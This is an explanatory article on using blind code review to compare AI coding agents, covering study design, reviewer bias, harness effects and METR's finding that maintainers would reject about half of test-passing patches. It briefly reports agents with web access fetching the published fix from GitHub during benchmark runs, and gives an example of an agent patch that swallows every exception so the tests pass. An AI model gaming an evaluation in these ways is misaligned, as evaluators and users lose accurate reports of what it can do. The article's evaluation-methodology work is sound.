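# Blind code review as a way to compare AI models on real engineering work

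## What is blind code review, and why compare AI models with it?

In blind code review, engineers judge a proposed change to a program without knowing who or what wrote it. To compare AI models this way, researchers give several models the same programming task. Engineers review the attempts without knowing which model produced each one, applying much the same standards as they would to a colleague's work, and the researchers turn their verdicts into acceptance rates or a ranking. Older forms of blind judging include orchestral auditions where the panel cannot see the player and journal reviews where referees are not told the authors' names.

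### A change that passes its tests and still fails review

Suppose an online shop's program for exporting orders to a spreadsheet crashes whenever a customer has left the phone number blank. A developer gives the bug report to a coding agent, a language model that works through a task by opening files, editing them and running commands. The software that gives the model these tools, along with its files and instructions, is called the harness. The same model may produce different code in another harness, so comparing models on this kind of work means comparing models in particular harnesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis accounts for this in its ranking of coding agents, where each row is an agent variant and different settings of one model have separate rows, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

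The agent produces a patch, a set of changes to the code with removed lines marked by a minus sign and added lines by a plus:

```diff
 def export_row(order):
-    return [order.id, order.customer.phone.strip()]
+    try:
+        return [order.id, order.customer.phone.strip()]
+    except Exception:
+        return [order.id, ""]
```

The program stopped when the old line tried to trim spaces from a missing phone number. The new version still trims the phone number, but writes an empty cell if anything goes wrong. The shop's automated tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. A new test exports an order without a phone number and checks that the cell is empty. The new test and all the older ones pass.

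The agent then submits the patch with a short description as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another. Merging a pull request means accepting it into the project's main code, and a maintainer is a developer with the authority to do that.

A careful maintainer would refuse this change because "except Exception" catches every error. When a damaged order had no customer record, the old program halted and somebody noticed, but the new one writes a row with an empty phone number and continues. No test covers that case. The shop's other export programs handle missing values with the project's helper function, "text_or_blank". Calling it here would have fixed the crash in one line without hiding other errors.

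The shop example is invented, but real patches fail in similar ways. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a C++ program needed a single new function, LOG_WARNING, to print all its warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to the standard error stream. A user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its output, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new destination. Under the task's grading criteria, this fault is a reason to block the merge.

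### What reviewers look for

In ordinary code review, someone other than the author reads a change, usually before it is merged into the main codebase. According to Google's published account of its own process, the author uploads a snapshot of the change, reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises and uploads again until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Almost every change needs three kinds of approval. Another engineer has to agree that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase has to agree that the change belongs there, and someone certified in the programming language has to confirm that it follows the house style. In most reviews, one person gives all three approvals.

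Google sees checking correctness as a benefit of review, but attaches more importance to checking whether other engineers will understand the change as the codebase grows, because people read code many more times than they write it. Owners want to know whether the code will be hard to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* has reviewers check for overly complex functions, poor names and unneeded functionality. Lu and colleagues also consider scope (a patch should change only what it has to), and they separate "blockers", which would stop a merge, from lesser faults that a maintainer might let through.

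By these criteria, the shop patch does well on scope and on the reported bug. It does badly on its effects elsewhere, because it hides errors that used to be visible, and on project conventions, because it doesn't use the existing helper. How much each failure matters is a judgement call. Google tells reviewers not to push for alternatives out of personal opinion, and to approve changes that improve the codebase even if they aren't perfect. A maintainer in a hurry could merge the patch and clean it up later. Because the decision depends on judgement, the reviewer's beliefs about the author can affect it.

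### What blinding hides

In blind code review, the judge does not know who or what wrote the code. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues hid authors' names from 300 Google engineers across 5,217 reviews. They avoided the word "blind" because "single-blind" in scientific publishing means that the author does not know the reviewer. They were concerned about bias against people, for example on grounds of gender, but did not measure whether hiding names reduced it.

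There is good evidence that labels can change how professionals judge code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, randomly varying whether the displayed author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Although the label carried no information about the code, reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author was shown as junior. The difference was small, about 0.15 standard deviations averaged over the three ratings.

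When a model wrote the code, an evaluator must hide several things from reviewers, and a study that hides one may still reveal another.

Hiding which model wrote a patch helps keep the model's reputation from influencing reviewers. The clearest evidence for this influence comes from outside programming. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models after seeing a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they were about to get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real capability, not on the description.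 The size of the effect may differ in code review, because the tasks were image generation, a job-application message and humorous acronyms, and participants rated a model they had worked with rather than a finished piece of code, but there is little reason to expect engineers to be immune.

Prior experience with a model may also bias a reviewer. An engineer who has spent months fixing one model's mistakes may look for its usual faults in any patch that bears its name, and miss the same faults in a rival's. Morabito and colleagues did not test this directly. They found that the framing affected frequent chatbot users as much as occasional ones, though 162 people is a small sample for detecting such a difference.

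Blind review can also hide **whether a person or an AI wrote the code**. Reviewers may distrust AI code in general, regardless of which model produced it. If that distrust applied equally to every model, it would lower all their acceptance rates without changing their order. But it would badly skew any comparison with human work. Evaluators often include a reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the task, for comparison, and a reviewer who could identify it might judge it less strictly.

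The strength of this distrust seems to depend on who is reviewing. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Participants dropped their first choice 17% of the time when told an AI had written it, and 6% of the time when told a human had. Nearly all of that difference came from the 79 students in the analysis. The 14 professionals switched only twice under each label, too few times to establish much either way.

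The Microsoft study by Butler and colleagues has the larger professional sample. Besides seniority, it varied a note saying whether the author had used AI, and the note had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, and the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. The Microsoft study is limited as evidence about comparing models because its note described a human who had used AI as a tool, not an agent working alone. Some participants may also have overlooked the note, which was in the commit message, the short text that accompanies a change. Still, the most likely reading is that prejudice against AI code is weak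 among engineers who use AI every day and stronger among others. An evaluator who recruits from both groups therefore has good reason to keep the review blind.

Hiding reviewers' verdicts from one another keeps their judgements independent. If a second maintainer can see that the first has rejected a patch, their agreement is weak evidence about the patch, and two reviews are worth little more than one. A study can completely hide which model wrote each patch and still lose this independence, for instance by collecting reviews in a shared thread where each person reads the comments above.

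### Kinds of verdict

Evaluators collect verdicts in three forms. The closest to everyday practice is a decision to accept the patch or request changes, two of the review outcomes listed in GitHub's *Reviewing changes in pull requests*. This gives an acceptance rate that a manager can understand, but the rate counts a patch rejected for one bad variable name the same as a patch that solves nothing.

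A rating on a scale keeps that difference. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked maintainers to accept or refuse each patch and to rate its progress towards being mergeable as a percentage.

In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two solutions to the same task and picks the better one. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,000 such choices from programmers working in their own editors. The tool shows two suggestions without naming the models behind them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real World LLM Coding Abilities*. Pairwise comparison works well when the solutions are close in quality, but the preferred one may still be a patch that no maintainer would merge.

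### Why evaluators want it in late 2026

The top models' automated scores have become hard to tell apart. In version 4.3 of its general Intelligence Index, from September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 points and Claude Opus 5 at 51. Artificial Analysis (2026) later described Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon. A two-point gap on a general index is little help to a team choosing a model for its own codebase. Rankings don't always agree, either. The ranking based on programmers' choices in *Copilot Arena* differed from those of existing evaluations.

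The shop patch illustrates the other reason. Most coding benchmarks have relied on test-based grading, in which a patch succeeds if it passes a fixed set of automated tests, but METR found that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the test-passing patches it collected from 2024 and 2025 agents. Benchmark designers have responded by trying to automate the maintainer's judgement as well. The current Coding Agent Index includes 132 tasks that score patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. In place of a reviewer, an AI grader (a language model) checks each patch against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria.

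Such a benchmark can catch many faults that tests miss, and it can run again for every new model. But its criteria are written before anyone has seen the patch. A rubric for the shop's bug might well require the standard helper function but have no criterion for swallowed errors, because its author did not foresee that an agent would catch every exception to fill one blank cell. A maintainer reading the patch can object to a fault that nobody had listed, and can judge the patch against the habits and plans of the team that will maintain the code.

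## How is a blind comparison run, step by step?

Suppose the online shop wants to choose between three models for its engineering work. It will give each model the same 30 tasks and ask six engineers to review the patches. Before the review begins, the shop will make several of the choices that decide the outcome.

### Choosing the tasks

The best tasks are real ones that engineers have already finished. Each comes with a request written for a practical reason and a human fix that can serve as a reference patch. The shop can draw its tasks at random from recently closed tickets. Picking them by hand is riskier, because the person choosing may favour work that suits a particular model.

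It also helps if the fixes are unpublished, because a model may have seen a public fix in training, and an agent with internet access can fetch it. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source projects. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Lu and colleagues' FrontierCode benchmark has unpublished tasks and allows some internet use, but a run scores zero if it is flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from private codebases that the firm licensed from other companies.

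The shop's own tickets are already private, but its engineers may remember them, so anyone who wrote or approved the original fix should not review that task.

### Freezing the repository and the request

The evaluator restores the repository to its state just before the human fix and deletes the later history so that an agent can't find the answer there. Tools and library versions must also work with the restored code, which is easy to get wrong. In *Model Showdown Round 5*, the developer Rob had four models build the same administration page for his blog, then judged the results without knowing which model had built each one. Before starting, he found that his machines lacked the version of Node.js the site needed, and that the agents' standing instructions would have led them to install the wrong version.

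Every model gets the same request, word for word. In his first draft of the request, Rob told each agent to name its branch after its own model. That would have put the model's name on the work and hinted to the agent that it was in a contest, so he changed the branch names to "run-1" through "run-4".

How much the request spells out can affect which model wins. Rob asked for a list of image folders that matched no blog post. Three models compared names exactly and reported eight such folders. Claude Opus 4.6 also got eight at first, but it noticed that one of them belonged to a post with a longer name, tried two other ways of matching, and found that only one folder was unused. A more precise request would have removed that difference. Lu and colleagues keep their task descriptions short, about a third as long as those in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, to test whether a model can work out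 what a maintainer would expect.

Equal budgets are harder to arrange than equal wording. Gradle, which makes a software build tool, gave two agents the same documentation bug and a limit of 50 turns each, but the amount of work in a turn varies. Liu and Han found that one DeepSeek model took 141 steps on hard tasks in one harness and 104 in another. Time limits can also affect models unequally. In Rob's test, Opus 4.6 worked for 28 minutes and Opus 4.7 for nine, so a 15-minute cap would have stopped only Opus 4.6. It is safer to set a generous limit that few runs will reach and to record what each run used.

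The evaluator also has to choose a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model deliberates before acting. Lu and colleagues run each model at every setting and report the best result. This is practical because their grading is automatic, but it gives models with more settings more chances at a lucky score. Human reviewers can't read that many patches, so the shop should choose one setting per model in advance.

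### One harness or each vendor's own?

The shop can run all three models in one harness, with the same tools and instructions, to isolate the differences between the models, or run each in its vendor's harness to test the products it would buy. The two designs can produce different winners.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, while the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standardised harness. The configuration of a single harness can also matter. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a model limited to about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of context at a time solved 72 of 169 tasks,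 up from 43, when the harness was configured to shorten old tool output and respond to stalled work.

A difference between two single runs may be luck, however, so Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in three harnesses. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the pass-or-fail outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also found that models mattered more than harnesses. Across its benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

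These results count against the idea that the harness usually matters more than the model, but they don't settle whether it does when models perform similarly. Liu and Han's models ranged from about 10 to 38 passes out of 45, and with gaps that wide the model is bound to matter more. Zhang and colleagues were writing about models that are nearly level, which is also when a buyer is most likely to want a blind review. Some pairings of model and harness clearly affect results. OpenCode, one of the three harnesses, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it doesn't continue a response that reaches the length limit, but it led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on scientific tasks and likewise found that neither harness was consistently better.

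So a shared harness may suit one model better than another. All these studies measured automated scores, but a harness can also complicate blind review if it includes instructions for writing comments, tests and descriptions, since reviewers see that material and a test suite may ignore it.

The shop is buying a product, so it should use each vendor's harness and present the result as a comparison of products. A researcher making a claim about the models themselves should use one harness for all of them, and preferably repeat the comparison in a second harness to check whether the ranking stays the same. The second run would double the number of patches to review.

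### How many attempts count?

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks vary more. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times, 16 of 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

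A few repeats may not fix this. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six closely matched pairings of model and harness on one task. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

If each task is attempted several times, the evaluator has to say how the attempts are combined. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is relevant to a developer who can generate five patches and recognise the good one, which itself requires code review. Repeated attempts also don't count as new tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) ran two configurations three times each on five tasks, then averaged the repeats so that the comparison used five paired observations, not fifteen.

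Reading the code takes the most work in a blind review, so the shop reviews only one attempt per task. For the same number of reviews, 30 tasks attempted once will usually give a better estimate of a model's average performance than ten tasks attempted three times, because each new task also adds a new run. The shop decides beforehand that the first attempt counts and that it will rerun an agent only if the machine or network fails. To see how much success varies between runs without adding reviews, it can run each agent a few more times and check those patches with tests alone, though this gives little information about whether code quality varies too.

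### Filtering and cleaning the patches

Reviewing only the patches that pass the tests saves a lot of time, but it can exclude good patches. METR did this and counted the others as rejected. Lu and colleagues give examples of good patches failing, such as when a test requires an exact error message or function name. In a side check on test-failing patches for 27 issues, METR found only one issue where maintainers would have accepted such a patch. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. A company's own test suite could be much worse, and if one model tends to choose unexpected names, the filter will reject more of its good patches than its rivals'.

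With 90 patches, the shop can review them all. In a larger study, a sensible compromise is to review every passing patch and a random sample of the failures. If 200 patches fail and reviewers accept two from a random sample of 20, the filter is probably excluding about 20 good patches.

Next, someone who will not review the patches removes author names, branch names, signatures in commit messages and any files that name the agent. METR also removed leftover debugging files, because nobody had told the agents to delete them. A buyer might reasonably leave them in, since an engineer would have to clean them up in daily use. Either rule works if it applies equally to every model and to the reference patches.

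The code and its comments should stay as they are, even if their style hints at the author, because rewriting them changes what the reviewers are judging. Descriptions are harder to handle. One of Rob's agents was asked for a screenshot and instead supplied 184 lines describing the page. Removing that description would have hidden distinctive writing that could hint at the author, but it would also have hidden the agent's failure to follow the request. The shop replaces all descriptions with the original ticket and accepts that it is comparing only code.

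### Who reviews what

Three models working on 30 tasks produce 90 patches. The shop adds 15 reference patches from 15 other tickets, for a total of 105. Each patch gets two reviews, so the six engineers do 210 reviews, or 35 each.

Every task has three patches and therefore six reviews, one for each engineer. Nobody has to see a task twice. This matters because an engineer who has read one solution knows where the difficulties are and may read the next one differently. METR's maintainers did see the same issues again in later rounds, and METR found no sign that this affected their decisions, but the shop can avoid the risk altogether. The first five tasks might look like this:

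| Task | Model A's patch | Model B's patch | Model C's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers 1 and 2 | Engineers 3 and 4 | Engineers 5 and 6 |
| 2 | Engineers 1 and 3 | Engineers 2 and 5 | Engineers 4 and 6 |
| 3 | Engineers 1 and 4 | Engineers 2 and 6 | Engineers 3 and 5 |
| 4 | Engineers 1 and 5 | Engineers 2 and 4 | Engineers 3 and 6 |
| 5 | Engineers 1 and 6 | Engineers 2 and 3 | Engineers 4 and 5 |

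These rows contain each of the 15 possible pairs of engineers exactly once. The three models can be assigned to the columns in six orders, so using each of the five rows once with every order covers all 30 tasks. Every engineer then reviews ten patches from each model, so an unusually strict engineer can't put one model at a disadvantage by reviewing more of its patches. Each pair also reviews one reference patch, so every engineer reviews five reference patches.

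A script randomly assigns the real tasks to the rows of the assignment table and shuffles each engineer's reading order. Each patch has a neutral number, and someone outside the review keeps the key that matches numbers to models. If an engineer has to skip a ticket because it's familiar, the simplest fix is to replace it before the models run.

The arrangement depends on one attempt per task. Three attempts would produce 285 patches, and each engineer would do 95 reviews and see each task three times.

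### What the reference patches are for

If the engineers accept a third of Model A's patches, the shop can't tell whether the model is poor or the engineers are strict unless they also review reference patches. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which had already been merged. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by that 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

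This baseline doesn't affect the order of the three models, because every rate is divided by the same number. Without it, though, the shop can't judge how good the winner is.

Reference patches also keep reviewers from assuming that every patch came from an AI. Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. If they still had doubts, 19.4% said they would block approval of a human-written pull request, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written one. These answers are self-reported, and actual reviews may differ. Still, it makes sense to tell reviewers that the set includes human-written patches without saying how many or which ones.

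Merged human patches can have flaws. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), audits of that benchmark often found overlooked edge cases in the original fixes, and one found a security vulnerability. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution now differs from the merged change. Such repairs make sense for an automated benchmark that needs a correct answer, but the shop should leave the human patches as they were because it wants to know how its reviewers treat the work it normally accepts.

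The references have to come from other tickets because each engineer already sees all 30 tasks. To keep the references comparable to the tasks, the shop draws 45 tickets together and picks the 15 references at random. The reference acceptance rate is still imprecise, since one more or one fewer accepted patch changes it by almost seven points. The human patches may also have gone through several rounds of comments before they were merged, whereas the models get a single attempt.

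### Reviewing and choosing a form of verdict

Engineers should review in the tool they use every day, where they can open surrounding files and find the places that call a function. Each engineer needs a private copy so nobody sees another's comments. Old versions of a repository often can't run the project's usual automated checks, a problem METR's maintainers had to work around. The shop can run the checks beforehand and attach the output to every patch.

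For the verdict, the team has to decide how much it cares about finding differences in quality between the models and how much it cares about whether any of them is good enough.

Pairwise comparison is the most sensitive to small differences. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses it because relative judgements need less calibration than absolute scales. Two engineers can disagree about what deserves 70 out of 100 and still agree on which patch is better. In the study, three experts made blinded comparisons in random order, and their agreement was 0.923 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That figure probably overstates how reliable the format is, because the experts were judging programs for evaluating agents, not ordinary patches. They also preferred the same system in 79.5% of comparisons, so many of the choices may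 have been easy.

Pairwise comparison doesn't show whether the preferred patch is fit to merge, and it takes more reading. Three models make three pairs per task. If each pair were judged twice, each of the six engineers could judge one pair per task, but together they would read 360 patches instead of 180.

Asking engineers to accept a patch or request changes holds it to an absolute standard, but can lose a lot of detail. Maintainers rejected about a third of METR's reference patches, yet rated the whole set, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected patches must have been close. A percentage rating keeps some of that detail. Engineers will use the scale differently, but the balanced allocation means each engineer's habits affect all three models about equally.

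The shop needs to know whether any model is good enough to use, so it asks reviewers for a decision first and a percentage second. If all three models are clearly good enough but too close to rank, it can run a pairwise round on new tasks. Collecting absolute and pairwise verdicts in the same sitting is less reliable, because a mediocre patch looks better beside a bad one.

The form also asks for the main reason for a rejection, the reviewer's confidence and the time taken. The reasons help the shop distinguish a model that breaks things from one that ignores house style. The confidence ratings show whether a narrow lead rests mostly on close calls, and the shop needs the times to work out the cost. After the verdict, the form can end by asking reviewers to guess who wrote the patch, to check whether the masking worked.

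### Unmasking

Before anyone opens the key, the shop writes down how it will turn the reviews into a result. It must specify how to score a patch when two engineers disagree (counting it as half accepted is one option), which measure decides the ranking, and how large a lead counts as meaningful. It also decides which patches to exclude. METR dropped about 2% of its patches because the files were corrupted, and a decision like that is easier to trust when the person making it doesn't know whose patches they are. The analyst can run the whole calculation with the models labelled X, Y and Z.

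A small change in weights can change the ranking. Rob scored each branch on seven weighted qualities before revealing the models, and reported 4.48 out of 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.36 for Opus 4.6, but his published weights and scores give 4.63 and 4.60. Moving five percentage points of weight from design to engineering judgement would put Opus ahead. Both sets of weights are reasonable, so the reviewer has to choose the weights before learning which model wrote each branch.

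## What did METR find when maintainers reviewed AI patches blind?

METR followed most of these steps in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush published in March 2026. Four open-source maintainers reviewed patches from five AI models and rejected roughly 60% of those that had passed the tests, compared with about a third of the human reference patches.

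The models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have replaced them all, so these acceptance rates are out of date. The study still matters to anyone comparing models, because human review seems to have changed their ranking. GPT-5 ranked second of the five by tests, but on one estimate based on the maintainers' verdicts, it did no better than the oldest model.

### The unblinded review of August 2025

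In an earlier trial, run from February to June 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Yet the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR needed to explain how both results could be true, and one possible explanation was that patches could pass the tests and still leave a developer with a lot of work.

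In August 2025, METR looked into this with 18 issues from the same trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in a simple harness, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the developers who made the original fixes. METR's researchers then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none could be merged as it stood, including the four that passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had faults in their documentation.

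One of the four patches that passed added a function for cutting up text without splitting an emoji. It worked, but the model had written its own code for counting characters instead of using the library's existing function, and had added unnecessary type checks. METR estimated that a person could fix the patch in 15 minutes. The average repair estimate was 42 minutes for all 15 patches and 26 minutes for the four that passed, which is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers took on average to do the tasks from scratch. METR describes these estimates as very rough. Its researchers made them by comparing each patch with the human version, and they didn't maintain either project.

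In the earlier review, the reviewers also knew that an AI had written every patch, and they reviewed no human patches, so nobody knew how many of those would have met the standard. For the March study, METR recruited actual maintainers, hid the source of each patch and mixed in human work. The tasks were also much smaller, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 before.

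### Four maintainers and 95 tasks

METR recruited its four reviewers by cold email. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one on pytest, a testing tool. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set.

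The patches came from existing Epoch AI runs, which all used the same harness. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub and sent them out in waves, with no two solutions to the same issue in one wave. When either of scikit-learn's two maintainers could have reviewed a patch, METR chose one at random.

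METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They didn't have the projects' automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly instructed the agents to write any. This favored the models, since missing tests had been the most common fault in the August review.

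METR's patch counts vary from one analysis to another. Maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The 31 came from a pilot and a side check, and METR left the maintainers' verdicts on them out of the main results, which count every patch that failed the tests as refused. Five models attempting 95 tasks made about 465 attempts, excluding corrupted patches, so around 200 of the refusals in the main results came from failed tests rather than a maintainer's review.

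The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, a random half of the original human fixes. Adding those to the 265 gives 312, but METR's check on whether maintainers grew stricter in later waves lists 329 reviewed patches that had passed the tests. METR doesn't explain the other 17.

### How far acceptance fell below the test scores

After METR adjusted for the 68% baseline, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

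We can work out the average rates from those two gaps. If T is the test pass rate and M is the share of all attempts that maintainers accepted, then T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2, so T is about 58% and M is about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68 raises that to about 57%, which means they would refuse the other 43%. This is what METR means by saying that maintainers would refuse "roughly half" of the test-passing patches even after the adjustment.

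Many of the refused patches needed only a little more work. When METR counted a patch as a success if its maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap shrank by about a third, from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

The gap appeared in all three projects, but its size varied a lot:

| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
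| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

Pytest may appear to have unusually high standards only because the one person who reviewed all of its patches is strict. The same goes for Sphinx. That strictness is less of a problem for comparing the models with one another, because a single maintainer judged every model's patches in each project.

Some readers thought the maintainers were too fussy. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (2026), a Hacker News discussion started by mustaphah, one commenter had been persuaded by the study until he saw a maintainer reject a patch over a code comment. He felt that such pedantic rejections weakened the findings considerably. Another commenter, kqr, estimated from METR's breakdown of rejection reasons that about a quarter of the test-passing changes didn't solve the intended problem.

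Both are partly right. An unnecessary comment takes seconds to delete, but pedantry can't explain the whole gap, because most of it remained when METR counted near misses as successes.

### What the verdicts showed about the five models

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR estimated it by fitting a curve relating each model's success to task length, once using the test results and once using the maintainers' decisions.

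| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

(METR's chart gives the average difference between the two sets of estimates as 27.5 hours, which must be a slip for minutes.)

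The exact values are uncertain, partly because SWE-bench Verified records task lengths only as broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to represent each range by a single number. Few tasks are very short or very long, so some estimates rest on little data. METR also doesn't mention adjusting for the reference patches when it describes the calculation. If it made no adjustment, some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop from 50 minutes to 8 reflects maintainers rejecting work that was good enough. METR considers the large difference in level the only solid result here.

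Still, GPT-5 did much worse in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests. It passed the tests on one more task than Claude Opus 4 and two fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a buyer looking only at test scores would have considered the three nearly equal. By the maintainers' decisions, GPT-5's time horizon was a quarter of Sonnet 4.5's and no longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had passed the tests on half as many tasks as GPT-5.

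METR also calculated the average adjusted gap for only the models that were the best available at their release. This excluded GPT-5 and lowered the average from 24.2 to 20.6 points. If every model counts equally in those averages, GPT-5's own gap was about 39 points (five times 24.2, minus four times 20.6), nearly double the average for Anthropic's models.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. METR concluded that GPT-5 was "substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic models".

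The reasons also differ between Anthropic's own models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing patches rose by only three, and most of the improvement was in quality, so tests alone would have missed nearly all of it.

This is good evidence that blind review can separate models that tests can't, but weaker evidence about GPT-5 itself. GPT-5 was the only OpenAI model in the study, and METR tested it in one harness. METR notes that Epoch's harness tended to produce lower scores than the vendors reported, and guesses that this affected test scores and maintainers' verdicts about equally. It didn't check whether the harness suited one company's models better than the other's. The sample is also small for ranking models that perform similarly.

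### Does dividing by 68% make sense?

METR treats maintainers' rejection of 32% of the reference patches as noise, and its adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches at the same rate. That assumption could be wrong in several ways, some of which would make the adjusted result too high and others too low.

Maintainers may have been harder on AI patches. METR didn't tell them which patches were AI-written, but it acknowledges that they might have guessed some of them. If suspicion led maintainers to accept only half of the good AI patches, the 39% of test-passing AI patches they accepted would imply that 78% were good, rather than METR's adjusted figure of 57%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and gone easier on them. In that case, the 68% acceptance rate for human patches is too high, and METR's adjustment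 again underestimates the models.

Other errors would make the adjustment too large. Maintainers may have been right to reject some of the human patches, because a project's standards can rise after a patch is merged, or because the patch had a flaw that everyone missed the first time. If a fifth of the human patches weren't good enough and maintainers rejected all of those, they accepted 85% of the good ones. Dividing 39% by 85% gives an adjusted rate of 46%.

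Maintainers can also accept bad patches by mistake, which METR's calculation doesn't account for. If *g* is the share of AI patches that are good and *f* is the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one, the observed acceptance rate is 0.68 × *g* + *f* × (1 − *g*). METR effectively sets *f* to zero, so an observed rate of 39% implies that 57% of the patches were good. If *f* were 10%, the same rate would imply that half were good.

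Nobody has measured these error rates, so we can't tell which effect was largest. METR could have learned more by having two maintainers review the same patches independently, but only one maintainer normally reviewed each patch.

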